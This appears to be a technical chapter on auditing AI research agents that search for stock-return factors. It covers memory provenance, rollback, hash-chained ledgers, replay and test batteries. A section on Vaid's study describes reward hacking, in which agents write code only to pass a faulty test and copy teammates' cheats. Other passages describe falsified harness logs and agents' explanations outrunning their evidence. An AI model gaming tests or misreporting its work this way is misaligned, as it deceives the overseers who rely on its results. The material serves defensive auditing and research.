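*Can AI Do Financial Research?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed record of an agent that seems to improve with experience. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, built formulas from 66 accounting variables to predict US stock returns between 1963 and 2024. For each of eight pairs of themes, such as profitability and investment, it made five proposals in each of seven generations. Before each new generation, it read the results of all earlier proposals for that pair, and its earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation.

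A proposal counted as a success if it predicted returns in the stated direction with a t-statistic above 1.96. In the first generation, 44% succeeded. The share dipped to 36%, rose to 78% in the sixth generation and ended at 70%. The best t-statistic rose from 4.47 to 6.26. With about 40 proposals in each generation, each percentage has a standard error of around 8 points, so the dip may be chance, but the rise is too large to be.

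The rise could still mean either that the agent learned what predicts returns or that it learned what fits this data set. Liu and colleagues call the process an "in-sample evolutionary search" because the agent read results from the same 62 years of data used to score its next proposals. Even an agent that only made small changes to successful formulas would show a rising success rate, because a small change rarely spoils a good fit. Liu and colleagues found that later proposals were often local variants of earlier successes, although the prompt required at least one new mechanism per generation.

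The agent also showed signs of learning. In the theme pair on investment and financing, it first combined companies' growth with new borrowing. It then switched to the level of debt, reasoning that rapid growth is more dangerous for a company that already owes a lot. A person can assess that reasoning, which wouldn't be possible with a random adjustment. The switch raised the t-statistic to 4.35, and using growth in factories and equipment raised it further to 5.39. The final signal was significant in all seven periods that Liu and colleagues examined, but standard risk factors fully explained the returns of a portfolio based on it.

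Across all pairs, 159 of the 280 proposals succeeded. Liu and colleagues then removed near-duplicates and made the remaining signals compete with each other, which left 38. They tested those 38 further.

| Test | Signals that passed |
|---|---|
| Strict correction for multiple testing (Bonferroni, 5% level) | 24 |
| Significant after 2010 | 16 |
| Significant in all seven periods | 12 |
| Returns beyond the five-factor Fama–French model | 8 |
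| Predictive power beyond the ten most similar published signals | 9 |
| The same, with a t-statistic above 3 | 6 |

Liu and colleagues summarise this as about six to nine signals surviving the strictest tests, but these are separate tests, and different signals passed them. Only one signal passed all three factor models and the comparison with published signals, which makes it the strongest candidate for a real discovery. It is also the one the search had the most opportunity to fit, because the agent built it in the last generation by combining the two best-scoring families of signals.

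There is little evidence in the best signals that the agent was learning. Seven of the ten surviving signals with the highest Sharpe ratios first appeared in the last four generations, but those generations made four-sevenths of all proposals, so we would expect about six by chance.

The signals also weakened over time, with an average t-statistic of 4.64 before 2000 and 3.01 afterwards. The shorter later period explains part of the drop, since it would lower the t-statistic of a signal of constant strength to about 3.8. The rest fits the usual decline of published patterns, which the language model had probably read about in training. The drop doesn't show whether the agent was learning or fitting the data, because the agent received results from both periods.

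Testing whether an agent is learning something general or just fitting its search data requires data that never reached its memory. Liu and colleagues suggest running the search on an early period, freezing it, and testing the signals on later years or in other markets. An operator can also plot each generation's success rate on the unused data to see whether it rises there too or only on the search data, which would mean the agent is fitting.

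### Bad habits that spread between agents

When several agents share a memory, one agent's shortcut can become common practice. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

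Agents rarely cheated when they worked alone. When the shared record contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw the cheats still copied them. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

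One explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission. With an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Another explanation is that the record gives agents a method, because it contains working code for a problem that honest code cannot pass. This would explain why even rejected cheats spread.

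The habit also carried over to new problems, but mainly within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. This is a reason to start each iteration in a new conversation. Liu and colleagues' agent instead kept its reasoning through all seven generations.

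Honest warnings were more effective than labels. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, and 2 after two warnings. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. Results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat. Other Claude models may not behave this way, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied such shortcuts far more often than GPT-5.5.

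Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with a test that invited cheating. A factor agent might copy a leak without recognising it as one. Warnings would then be less likely, because another agent would first have to notice the error.

### Limiting the influence of an entry

**Provenance.** Every memory entry should carry the information needed to trace it. The following entry is invented:

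```
entry            0347
type             lesson
text             Volume signals work better after smoothing.
contract         c91e...
based on trials  0212, 0288, 0301
entries read     0198, 0212, 0245
windows used     discovery
model            name and version
status           quarantine
```

The "entries read" line is the most likely to be missing. It lists what the language model had in its context when it wrote the entry, and without it nobody can find the later entries that depend indirectly on a bad result. Wang and colleagues record the same information, but point out that it proves only that the model was shown an entry, not that the entry influenced it. The list takes almost no storage. However, if an agent reads its whole memory every time, each entry will list every earlier one and the record becomes useless. Provenance works better when each call receives only a few relevant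 entries, as in SEADS.

A **quarantine** lets the operator log a new success at once but delay its influence on proposals. During the delay, the operator checks when each input became available and tests the factor on separate data. In the earlier example, a second independent test with the same error rates would pass 32 of the 40 real ideas and about 2 of the 47 worthless ones, cutting the share of passing ideas that are worthless from 54% to 7%.

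A second test has serious drawbacks in finance. It needs as much data as the first to have the same power, and it rejects a fifth of the real ideas that passed the first. Once its results begin to guide proposals, its data also become part of the search.

**Confidence limits.** An entry based on two trials should count for less than one based on fifty. Yu and colleagues multiply each edit's credit by a weight that grows with the number of trials and the consistency of the outcomes. One part of the weight is

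1 − standard deviation of the credit / (size of the average credit + 0.03)

with a minimum of zero. An edit with an average credit of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05 gets a weight of zero, so the agent ignores it. After an initial period, the agent also chooses 35% of its edits at random, whatever the memory contains. These limits slow the agent down when the memory is right. In tests on Chinese stocks, adjusting credit for the quality of the original factor helped, but the results depended on how strongly the memory guided the search.

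Recording failures keeps an agent from repeating dead ends, but a hard ban on what failed can exclude good ideas. Yu and colleagues penalise a type of edit only after at least five trials. The penalty grows with the failure rate, and the system halves it while that rate is below 80%. Even at the full penalty, the agent may choose the edit if the alternatives look worse. This caution is justified because an edit with a true success rate of 50% has a 19% chance of failing at least four of its first five trials.

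Failures that involve a leak or an exploited flaw need different treatment, because Vaid's results suggest that an agent may copy a rejected shortcut if it can read the code. The full code belongs in the trial ledger, where auditors can find it. The agent needs only a short note on what went wrong, although a note helps it less than the code would in avoiding close variants of the mistake.

Markets change, so a memory entry from a period of low interest rates may mislead the agent later. When Xiong and colleagues deleted entries that their agents had seldom retrieved, memory size fell by 60% to 85% and performance by less than two percentage points. Deleting entries that had led to poor results was riskier. It improved the performance of all three agents when a reliable evaluator judged the results, but lowered the network agent's accuracy from 61% to 53% when a language model judged them.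 For a factor agent, giving entries a fixed expiry date is therefore safer than deleting them based on recent backtests, although the agent will eventually retest some ideas that have already failed.

### Rolling back a bad entry

Suppose an audit finds that trial 0212 used the volume of the full day at midday. Marking the entry as wrong is not enough, given how many of Vaid's agents copied a cheat after an audit had reversed it. Removing the entry alone is not enough either, because lesson 0347 and the factors that followed from it would remain. A full rollback has five steps:

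1. Stop the agent and save a copy of the memory for the audit.
2. Find every entry that cites trial 0212 or was written with it in context. Then find the entries that depend on those, and continue until no more appear.
3. Remove all of them from the memory that the agent reads, including lessons and accepted factors.
4. Recalculate any averages from the remaining trials. In a memory like AlphaMemo's, one bad factor also changes the credit of other edits, because it enters the average to which the system compares them.
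5. Leave all the trials in the ledger. They still count towards the number of trials when correcting for luck.

The operator can then fix the leak and retest the removed factors. Those that pass may return as new entries, but they start in quarantine because a false result led the agent to them.

This procedure will remove some sound work, because a bad entry doesn't always affect the work exposed to it. If the agent reads its entire memory at every iteration, rolling back means restoring the last copy from before trial 0212. Regular snapshots make this easy, but if an error is discovered after three months, the rollback discards three months of research.

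Storing fewer derived entries reduces the work of tracing them. An agent that rebuilds its lessons from the log at each iteration, as Wang and colleagues recommend, has no stored lessons to trace, though it still has to deal with trials based on earlier faulty guidance. In their tests, this approach also made the fewest language model calls on average, partly because the agent sometimes used the records directly and in some cases finished its tasks in fewer steps.

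### Audits between cycles and fresh-memory runs

An operator can also check the memory for problems before anyone has identified a bad entry. EvoQuantLab, Yang and colleagues' system that searches in cycles under frozen rules, does this after every cycle. Its audit measures how much performance falls from the training data to the development data, how much results vary with the random seed, how complex the formulas are, and how many trials the search used.

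It also repeats the search on data with no real pattern in them. The system shuffles blocks of the data to break the link between signals and returns, then runs a search with the same number of trials and records the best score. After B such searches, it computes

p = (1 + number of shuffled searches that matched or beat the real one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 99 shuffled searches do at least as well as the real search, p is 0.04. A high p means the search procedure can produce equally good results from noise.

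The audit ends with a diagnosis, such as overfitting through selection, suspected leakage or insufficient evidence, which determines what the system reviews next. For suspected leakage, the system checks the data and the split between periods; for overfitting through selection, it reviews the trial budget. The review uses no results from the held-out data.

Shuffled searches are cheap for EvoQuantLab because it varies most formulas with a conventional search algorithm instead of a language model. One of Gencay's searches cost $1.80 with GPT-4.1, so 99 at that price would cost about $180. A p of 0.05 requires at least 19 shuffled searches, which would cost about $34. Like other tests for luck, this one doesn't detect leaks. It can also understate the role of luck if the shuffled searches cover only the latest cycle but the real search began with knowledge from earlier cycles on the same data.

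To test the memory's effect, the operator can run the same agent with an empty memory, using the same data and number of trials, and compare its factors with those from the normal run on data that neither run has used. A third run can keep the stored formulas but shuffle their scores. If it does as well as the normal run, the stored scores are not helping, and the agent may benefit only from having a list of formulas to vary.

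Each comparison needs several repetitions, because two runs of the same agent can differ by chance. With three versions and five repetitions of each, the operator must run 15 searches instead of one. The unused data can serve for only one such comparison, because they then become part of the search.

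## Keeping a log that an auditor can check

Correcting for luck, rolling back a bad memory entry and settling a dispute about a backtest all require an accurate record of what the agent did. The main record is the trial ledger, which logs every trial, including failures and refused proposals. It is append-only, meaning that software can add records but cannot change or delete them. Auditors often arrive months after a search, so they need enough detail to repeat the work and some assurance that nobody has altered the log since.

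### What a usable record contains

Huang and colleagues' crypto agent logs each hypothesis with its rationale, formula, scores and interpretation, and the decision about what to try next. A reader can follow the search from these fields, but repeating a trial also requires the exact versions of the code, data and language model.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Trial number and contract hash | Which rules applied, and is a trial missing from the sequence? |
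| Hypothesis | What did the agent predict, and in which direction? |
| Rationale | What reason did the agent give? |
| Code fingerprint | Which formula and settings ran? |
| Data fingerprint | Which version of the data did the test use? |
| Model version and settings | Which language model made the proposal? |
| Prompt | What instructions and context did the model receive? |
| Memory entries read | Which earlier results could have influenced the proposal? |
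| Result | What did the evaluator return, including errors? |
| Decision | Did the candidate pass, fail or meet a refusal, and at which gate? |
| Approver | Which person or program made that decision? |
| Event time | When did the trial or market event happen? |
| Ingestion time | When did the system receive the information? |

*Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?* (Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger for financial research agents. The ledger takes a hash, or fingerprint, of one package containing the code and every setting that affects its trades, such as the list of assets, the trading calendar and the cost assumptions. The operator must also keep the package, because nobody can reconstruct it from the hash.

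The two times matter when data change. Suppose a gate accepts a factor on 10 March, and on 20 March the data vendor corrects a return from 3 March. Benhamou and colleagues' ledger would keep the original record and add the correction separately, so an auditor can still see which figure the gate used. If a restart after a crash repeats an update, the ledger returns the stored record, so the same result isn't counted twice.

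Logs often record the settings someone configured instead of the ones that were used. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) examined 2,957 logged runs of agents on synthetic financial tasks. For Anthropic's models, the logs showed a temperature of zero, the setting that minimises randomness, but the software had never sent that setting to the provider. When the software could not find a decision in a model's answer, it filled in a default, and the logs do not distinguish these defaults from real decisions. Storing the exact request and the raw answer avoids both problems.

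The approver field should come from a system the agent doesn't control. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an agent often logs its own approvals. A logged click in the agent's chat window shows only that the interface registered a click under someone's account. An approval in a separate system, tied to the fingerprint of the code, is much better evidence.

### How a hash chain reveals an edit

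In a hash chain, each record includes the hash of the record before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for AI agents, uses the formula

hash of record n = SHA-256(hash of record n − 1, n, contents of record n)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The following three records are invented, and the hashes are shortened from their usual 64 characters.

| Record | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
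|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sharpe ratio 0.3, failed | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | Sharpe ratio 0.4, failed | a41c | 7be9 |
| 3 | Sharpe ratio 1.6, passed | 7be9 | d052 |

Suppose someone changes record 2 to "Sharpe ratio 1.4, passed". A verification program recomputes the hash from the new contents and gets, say, 93f0, which doesn't match the stored 7be9. If the person also replaces the stored hash with 93f0, the chain breaks at record 3, which still has 7be9 as the previous hash. Deleting record 2 also breaks the chain, because no remaining record has the hash that record 3 lists as the previous one.

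Zhang keeps a ledger of this kind, which records proposals, refusals, trials, crashes, moves from one stage to the next and openings of the holdout window. If anyone edits, removes or reorders a record, the software stops the campaign. It also writes a receipt to the ledger before it opens a holdout. The holdout then counts as used even if the program crashes, so nobody can look at a disappointing result, blame a crash and try again.

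### What an intact chain does not prove

A hash chain does not prove that a log's records are true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested aider, a coding agent, by adding a hash chain to the log that its harness writes (a harness is the software that runs an agent and connects the model to its tools). They then made the harness write false logs in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The chain passed verification every time, because the harness computed each hash from the false text. Signatures have the same weakness. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) acknowledges that in *NovaFabric*, a system for recording agent runs, anyone who holds the signing key can sign a false record and no later check will detect it.

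A log with an intact chain does not prove that no trial ran outside the system. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) protects the events it receives but explicitly does not guarantee that it receives them all. A log can have gaps even when nobody intends to deceive. Dai and colleagues ran the coding agent SWE-agent without modification, and in 19 of 28 runs its log omitted tool calls that the model had made and the harness had refused. In finance, an analyst could copy the price data to a laptop, try 50 variants of a factor and submit only the best. The ledger would contain one trial, and its chain would be intact. The chain would also be intact if someone started the ledger after 200 unrecorded trials.

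A hash chain alone can't show that nobody has rebuilt it, because a person with full access to the ledger can change an early record and recompute every later hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log still requires trust in its operator if it runs within the operator's own systems.

### Timestamps, a single entry point and a second record

External timestamps let an auditor detect a rebuilt chain. The operator regularly sends the latest hash to an outside service, which returns a signed statement of the hash and the time. The auditor recomputes the chain up to that record and compares the result with the signed hash. The service receives only the hash, so it learns nothing about the firm's strategies. With daily timestamps, someone could still rebuild up to a day of recent records undetected.

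An operator can timestamp several ledgers and present only the most flattering one. Registering each campaign with someone outside the research team before it starts makes this harder. NovaFabric's design also has independent witnesses sign its log, so the operator can't easily present different versions to different auditors.

Unrecorded trials need a different control. In Gencay's system, every strategy the agent composes passes through one evaluation function, which also supplies the ledger's entries. The agent has no other way to obtain a backtest, so Gencay calls the ledger "complete by construction". This claim covers the agent's search, but not trials run by a person with a separate copy of the data. An operator can narrow that gap by giving only the evaluator access to the validation and holdout data. The evaluator should also log the start of a trial before it returns a score. Otherwise,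 if it crashes after returning the score but before logging the trial, someone has a result that is missing from the ledger.

Auditors can test whether the ledger is complete by comparing it with a record from another source. Dai and colleagues kept such a record outside the harness, covering its messages to and from the model, the programs it started and the files it changed. A program then checked each record against the other to find events missing from the ledger and fabricated entries. Using comparison rules fixed in advance, it detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

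These results are encouraging, but all the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes. In an earlier test, the program flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs when it used only the exemptions named beforehand. The number fell to one after Dai and colleagues added exemptions for text that a harness may legitimately write. They devised some of these exemptions after reading those logs, so other operators will probably need a similar period of adjustment.

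The location of the second record also matters. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues changed a failed software test to a pass before either the model or the log received the result. The record of messages contained the same falsehood as the log. Only the record of programs, which included each test's exit code, revealed the change, and it did so in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. For a research agent, the second record should therefore include output taken directly from the evaluator. A data server's access log, a computing cluster's list of jobs and the model provider's copy of each call can also serve as second records.

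### The lost specification

Zhang's rebuilt specification for the QQQ rule reproduced the stored discovery Sharpe ratio to six decimal places. This is strong evidence that he had recovered the right rule, since a different set of trades would almost never produce the same figure, but two specifications can still differ in a condition that had no effect on the earlier data. If the original rule had excluded trades above a very high premium, and no trade in the discovery window had reached it, a version without that limit would have matched perfectly and could still have behaved differently in the holdout. A stored hash of the original specification would have settled the question, because Zhang could have compared it with a hash of the rebuilt file.

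### What an auditor can replay

A replay repeats a logged step and compares the new result with the old one. Backtests replay well because the evaluator is ordinary code. Zhang's evaluator fixes its 2,000 random resamples in advance, so each run draws the same ones. With the same code, data and software versions, an auditor should get the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. A larger difference means some input has changed or the log is wrong.

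Model calls are less predictable. Khatchadourian had several models handle the same cases repeatedly and measured how often all attempts agreed. On 50 cases about errors in financial data, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three attempts 84% of the time but called the same tools in the same order only 26% of the time. In one case about a negative trade price, it decided to quarantine the record in all three attempts but called the tool that alerts a person in only one.

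Fixing the random seed and setting the temperature to zero did not guarantee that a model would repeat its decisions. With both settings, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same decision every time on all 50 compliance cases, but GPT-OSS 20B did so on only 86% of them.

The number of attempts also affects these percentages. If a model gives its usual answer with probability 0.9 and one other answer the rest of the time, the chance that k attempts all agree is

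0.9^k + 0.1^k

which is 73% for three attempts and 43% for eight. An auditor therefore can't fairly compare agents that had different numbers of attempts. Agreement is not evidence of quality either. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent may repeat a decision because it overlooks the same fact each time.

The practical solution is to store the model's complete response and replay everything that follows from it. NovaFabric has a mode that supplies stored responses in place of the model, and in ten test scenarios it made no live model calls. But only two of the ten workloads that used tools ran to completion, because the system could not also supply the stored tool responses. A research agent's log therefore needs to include what the data queries and the evaluator returned, as well as what the model wrote.

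An auditor can replay stored responses to confirm that a proposal leads to the recorded result. Confirming that the model made the proposal requires the provider's copy of the call or another outside record. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched the researchers' own record exactly.

### An audit in five steps

Auditors should agree with the operator on what they are checking before they open the log. Zhao recommends stating the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For example, "the ledger contains every backtest that the agent's account ran in March under contract c91e" is specific enough to check, while "our agent logs everything" is too vague.

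Zhao allows three verdicts on the claim that the ledger lists every backtest: supported, contradicted and undecidable. One confirmed backtest outside the ledger contradicts the claim. Supporting it is much harder, because the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any missing backtest. Zhao proves that the agent's own records can't provide this evidence, however well they are signed, if the agent's side can omit an action without affecting any other record. The proof assumes that the outside record is accurate. Zhao has not tested the method in a real audit.

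The audit can then proceed in this order:

1. **Verify the chain.** Recompute every hash from the first record, then compare the results with the external timestamps. Check that the first timestamp dates from the start of the campaign and not from shortly before the audit. A break may be the result of a storage fault, so it calls for an explanation before an accusation.

2. **Recount the trials.** Count the individual records instead of accepting the reported total, on which the correction for luck depends. Then compare them with the data server's or cluster's log in both directions. The agent needs its own account on those systems. If people share the account, the auditor can't tell who ran an extra backtest, and the verdict for that backtest is undecidable. Repeated entries also need a clear rule. In three screening rounds by Cai and colleagues, 87 entries represented only 77 distinct candidates,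 because five earlier rejections came back in both later rounds.

3. **Replay a sample.** Rerun every accepted finding and a random selection of the rest. If 5% of the records are wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 79% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance.

4. **Trace one accepted finding back through memory.** Start with the final code and work backwards through its earlier versions, the prompts and the memory entries that the model read. Cai and colleagues' records make part of this possible. For a factor based on gross profit and earnings surprises, their agent read a stored lesson that recommended extra controls for company size and valuation. It cited the lesson, added the controls and raised the factor's Sharpe ratio from 2.95 to 3.35. An auditor would next open the lesson, find the trials behind it and check whether they used the same years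 of data. It is also worth comparing the original idea with the code. The neglected-company factor was supposed to measure investor attention over about 60 days and exclude property companies, but the final version used 10 days and did not exclude them.

5. **Look for gaps.** Check for missing trial numbers, unfinished tasks, periods without records and results without a matching proposal. In one production run, Cai and colleagues logged 70 tasks that started and 69 that finished, but collected only 68 factors, of which 66 had scores. They could identify these gaps because they had logged the starts. For their research as a whole, they lack complete task histories, and some model labels no longer correspond to a known model. Nobody can recover the exact number of backtests from those records.

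A missing record doesn't prove that anyone broke a rule. If a storage failure destroyed an hour of approval records, the auditor can't tell whether a trial from that hour was approved. Zhao recommends reporting the case as undecidable, naming the record that would have settled it, and listing the loss as a separate failure of record-keeping.

### How far to trust the agent's explanation

A log usually includes the agent's account of why it made a proposal. The language model generates that account as text, and the stated reason may have had little effect on the choice. NovaFabric therefore records the agent's interactions with other systems, such as model calls and file changes, and does not claim to capture the model's internal reasoning.

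In 2025 experiments by Li and colleagues, trading agents kept most of their predictions after the news and prices had changed. This gives some reason to doubt agents' explanations of their decisions. If an agent explains a purchase by citing good news and makes the same purchase after the news turns bad, the news was probably not the reason. The evidence is only indirect, because the experiments measured decisions and did not compare them with the agents' explanations.

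An agent's explanations can also go beyond its results. Cai and colleagues describe a factor about how companies recognise losses, which performed badly in every version that followed the original hypothesis. The agent rightly left the hypothesis as a failure instead of reversing the factor's direction to get a better score. But it then wrote a note that drew a broad explanation of how the market works from this one failure. The saved versions and scores support the finding that the factor performed badly, but nothing in the log supports the broader explanation.

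Reviewers tend to give an agent's own account too much weight. Dai and colleagues had three language models identify the fault that a coding agent had worked on, quote their evidence, and label each quotation as corroborated or as resting only on the agent's word. The share of evidence the models labelled as corroborated was 18, 55 and 46 percentage points higher than the share a mechanical check supported. Between 4% and 15% of their quotations did not appear in the material.

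The agent's text is still useful because it can help an auditor find the right trial or memory entry, which the auditor then has to check against the code and results. With the full log, the three models identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% with only the final code.

An operator can test an agent's stated reason for a proposal. If the agent says that lesson 0347 led to the proposal, the operator can run the same prompt perhaps 20 times with that lesson and 20 times without it. If similar proposals appear equally often in both sets, the lesson probably made little difference. Testing one explanation this way takes 40 model calls, so it is practical only for findings that matter. It also requires the original model, which the provider may have withdrawn.

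### What logging costs

**Storage** needs are modest for text. Dai and colleagues needed an outside record 1.08 times the size of the logs it checked, but theirs took up 2.78 times the logs' size because two of the harnesses rewrote their whole log at every step and the system kept each copy. A research agent that sends its full memory with every prompt creates similar duplication, which the operator can avoid by storing each memory entry once and listing its hash in the records that use it. Market data take more space, since an exact replay requires every version of the data that the agent used.

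Logging can also slow the agent down. NovaFabric drops or summarises events when its buffer is full, so that recording never delays the work. That is sensible for an agent that serves customers, but a research agent can usually wait, so its evaluator should not run a trial that it can't log.

**Confidentiality** is harder to manage because a complete ledger contains the firm's best formulas, all its failed ideas and sometimes passwords that ended up in a prompt. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of each record and lets the operator disclose individual events to an auditor. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers a hash of the sensitive contents instead of the contents, so the operator can later erase them without breaking the chain. Once the contents are erased, an auditor can confirm that a decision took place but can't replay it. The operator should therefore keep them at least as long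 as anyone uses the finding, and longer if the law requires it.

Automatic removal of secrets helps, though the evidence for it is limited. After its rules were fixed, NovaFabric removed all 14 types of planted password and access key and left nine harmless lookalikes in place. Such rules match only known patterns, so they will not identify a valuable trading formula.

The drawback that operators most easily overlook is the log's volume. A person would need 14 hours to read the 420 later implementations by Cai and colleagues' agent at two minutes each, even without opening the prompts or earlier versions.

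Reading every log in full would not catch most alterations. Dai and colleagues made one careful change in each of 115 logs and gave the original and altered versions to reviewers, who saw one log at a time. By majority vote, groups of three people flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. The language model that best told the two apart flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Programs should therefore check every hash, count and cross-reference, and people should read the exceptions and trace a few accepted findings from start to finish.

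## Testing the agent itself, not only its findings

Even if a finding passes every check on its data, trial count and log, the operator may not know whether to trust the agent's next finding as much. That depends on how often the agent accepts worthless ideas, how often it misses real ones, and whether it would reach similar conclusions if run again.

### Why one good result is not enough

Suppose an agent tests 300 factors and accepts 14, and a portfolio of the 14 has a Sharpe ratio of 0.9 in the test years. Pan and colleagues point out three possible explanations. The gate may be sound and have picked factors that really predict returns. A hidden bug may be leaking future information into the tests. Or the agent may have searched in a lucky window, whose patterns happened to continue for a few years. The Sharpe ratio would be the same in all three cases, but only a sound gate gives the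 operator a reason to trust the next search.

Tracking the 14 factors with live data would eventually settle whether they work, but it would take years and reveal little about the factors the agent finds next. An operator can learn more about the agent by rerunning its search in other periods and by giving it data with a known right answer.

### Rerunning the whole search at past dates

Pan and colleagues call the first approach a rolling protocol. It works as follows:

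1. Choose a past date, such as the end of 2019, and give the agent only the ten years of data before it.
2. Run the complete search, from new hypotheses to the gate.
3. Combine the accepted factors into a portfolio and record its returns over the following months.
4. Move forward a year, slide the ten-year window along, and search again. The agent keeps its library and its written lessons, and new factors must differ from those it has already accepted.

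Between searches, Pan and colleagues re-estimate the factor weights every four months. They compare the agent with a static version that starts with the same library and updates the weights on the same schedule but never searches again. The gap between the two shows what repeated searching adds.

The procedure is expensive. Six yearly dates require about six full searches, and three repetitions bring the total to 18.

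### How SEADS and five other systems fared

Pan and colleagues tested their own agent, SEADS, against five systems they rebuilt, including Huang and Fan's. Four of the five use a language model, and the other, AlphaForge, searches for formulas without one. Each system could propose 300 factors using data from 2010 to 2019. The table gives averages over five runs, except in the last column, where they are over three. Where there are two figures, the first is for a dataset of about 400 published company characteristics and the second is for a dataset of 87 simpler accounting and market variables.

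| System | Factors accepted | Average Sharpe ratio per factor | Average highest correlation with another factor | Sharpe ratio, rolling test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaForge | 5 / 2 | 0.34 / -0.08 | 0.96 / 0.74 | not run |
| RD-Agent(Q) | 39 / 47 | 0.19 / -0.01 | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.82 |
| AlphaAgent | 31 / 33 | 0.12 / 0.09 | 0.82 / 0.67 | 0.82 |
| QuantaAlpha | 61 / 35 | -0.01 / 0.04 | 0.65 / 0.61 | 0.90 |
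| Huang and Fan's system | 96 / 85 | 0.41 / 0.11 | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.91 |
| SEADS | 14 / 14 | 0.25 / 0.16 | 0.65 / 0.46 | 0.96 |

Pan and colleagues call the first three measures productivity, performance and novelty, and no system leads on all three. Huang and Fan's system accepted the most factors, but many were near-copies. SEADS accepted few factors, but they were more distinctive, partly because its gate rejects any candidate with a correlation of 0.7 or more with a known factor.

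The differences in performance between the systems are less certain than they look, and Pan and colleagues say that most of them are not reliable. Repeated runs of a system gave similar averages, but all the runs used the same test years. Over 71 months, chance alone typically moves a single factor's Sharpe ratio by about 0.4.

The rolling test used the first dataset and combined each system's factors with all 400 characteristics. A portfolio of the characteristics alone had a Sharpe ratio of 0.62, and every system improved on it. The static version of SEADS reached only 0.71, which suggests that most of SEADS's advantage came from searching again each year. But the test covered only five or six searches and ignored trading costs. The language model's hindsight may also have helped the version that kept searching.

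Some of the negative findings are more useful to an operator than the ranking:

- In 14 of 15 runs, a portfolio of the accepted factors had a lower Sharpe ratio than the average single factor in it. A gate that judges factors one at a time therefore doesn't ensure a good portfolio.
- In one run, RD-Agent(Q) accepted 57 factors, and a separate check flagged 18 of them for using later data or for ranking stocks across different dates. The system's own evaluator has no check for look-ahead. Some of the 18 may be harmless, since the check is strict, and the table leaves all of them out.
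- Without the component that plans each round, SEADS accepted 37 factors instead of 14, but their average Sharpe ratio fell from 0.25 to 0.10. More findings can be a sign of a worse agent.
- SEADS revises candidates that narrowly fail and tests them again. Without this step, the average Sharpe ratio fell to 0.08. The revisions don't count towards the 300 proposals, so SEADS had more attempts than the table implies.

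### A test battery

Rolling tests use real history, where nobody knows which factors are genuine. The following tests mostly use data or cases with a known answer.

| Test | What the operator supplies | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | Returns that nothing in the data predicts | False findings no more often than the permitted rate, such as 5% |
| Planted signal | The same kind of data with one real predictor | Detection at least as often as an equally strict conventional test |
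| Planted leak | An input that contains later information | Rejection before the backtest |
| Repeated runs | The same data and instructions, with a fresh start each time | The same verdict in most runs |
| Published anomalies | A mix of effects that lasted and effects that disappeared | Correct sorting of the two groups |

**Noise and planted signals.** Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, ran the first two tests on four agents. Each dataset contained 700 months of simulated returns and eight possible predictors, and the agent had to decide whether its forecasting model would beat the historical average on later data. In 110 of the datasets, nothing predicted returns, but the agents reported a winning model in 16% to 44% of them. A conventional regression test, corrected for the number of predictors, made this mistake in 8%.

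Liu then added a sentence to the instructions for three of the agents, telling them to report success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, taking into account everything they had tried. The real predictor in this comparison explained 1% of the variation in monthly returns. Liu reran the two GPT models without the added sentence, so their error rates differ slightly from those in the first experiment.

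| | False findings, without and with the sentence | Real predictor detected, without and with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% → 3% | 74% → 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% → 0% | 59% → 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% → 1% | 71% → 15% |
| Regression test | 8% | 56% |

Sol would be the best agent in the table if judged on noise alone, but with the added sentence it misses nearly every real predictor. An agent that always answers "nothing found" would pass a noise test perfectly, so a noise test should be paired with a test of whether the agent detects real predictors. The high detection rates without the sentence are also misleading, because none of the three agents showed a clear advantage over the regression test when Liu made it as lenient as the agent being compared.

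A noise test needs many datasets. An agent with a true error rate of 5% has a 60% chance of producing no false findings in ten runs. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 runs without a false finding.

Noise made from real returns can contain repeated sequences that a model can use to forecast. This happened in an earlier experiment, where Liu built returns by repeatedly sampling from real ones and some of the submitted models exploited sequences that occurred twice. Shuffling blocks of real returns, with each block used once, avoids this.

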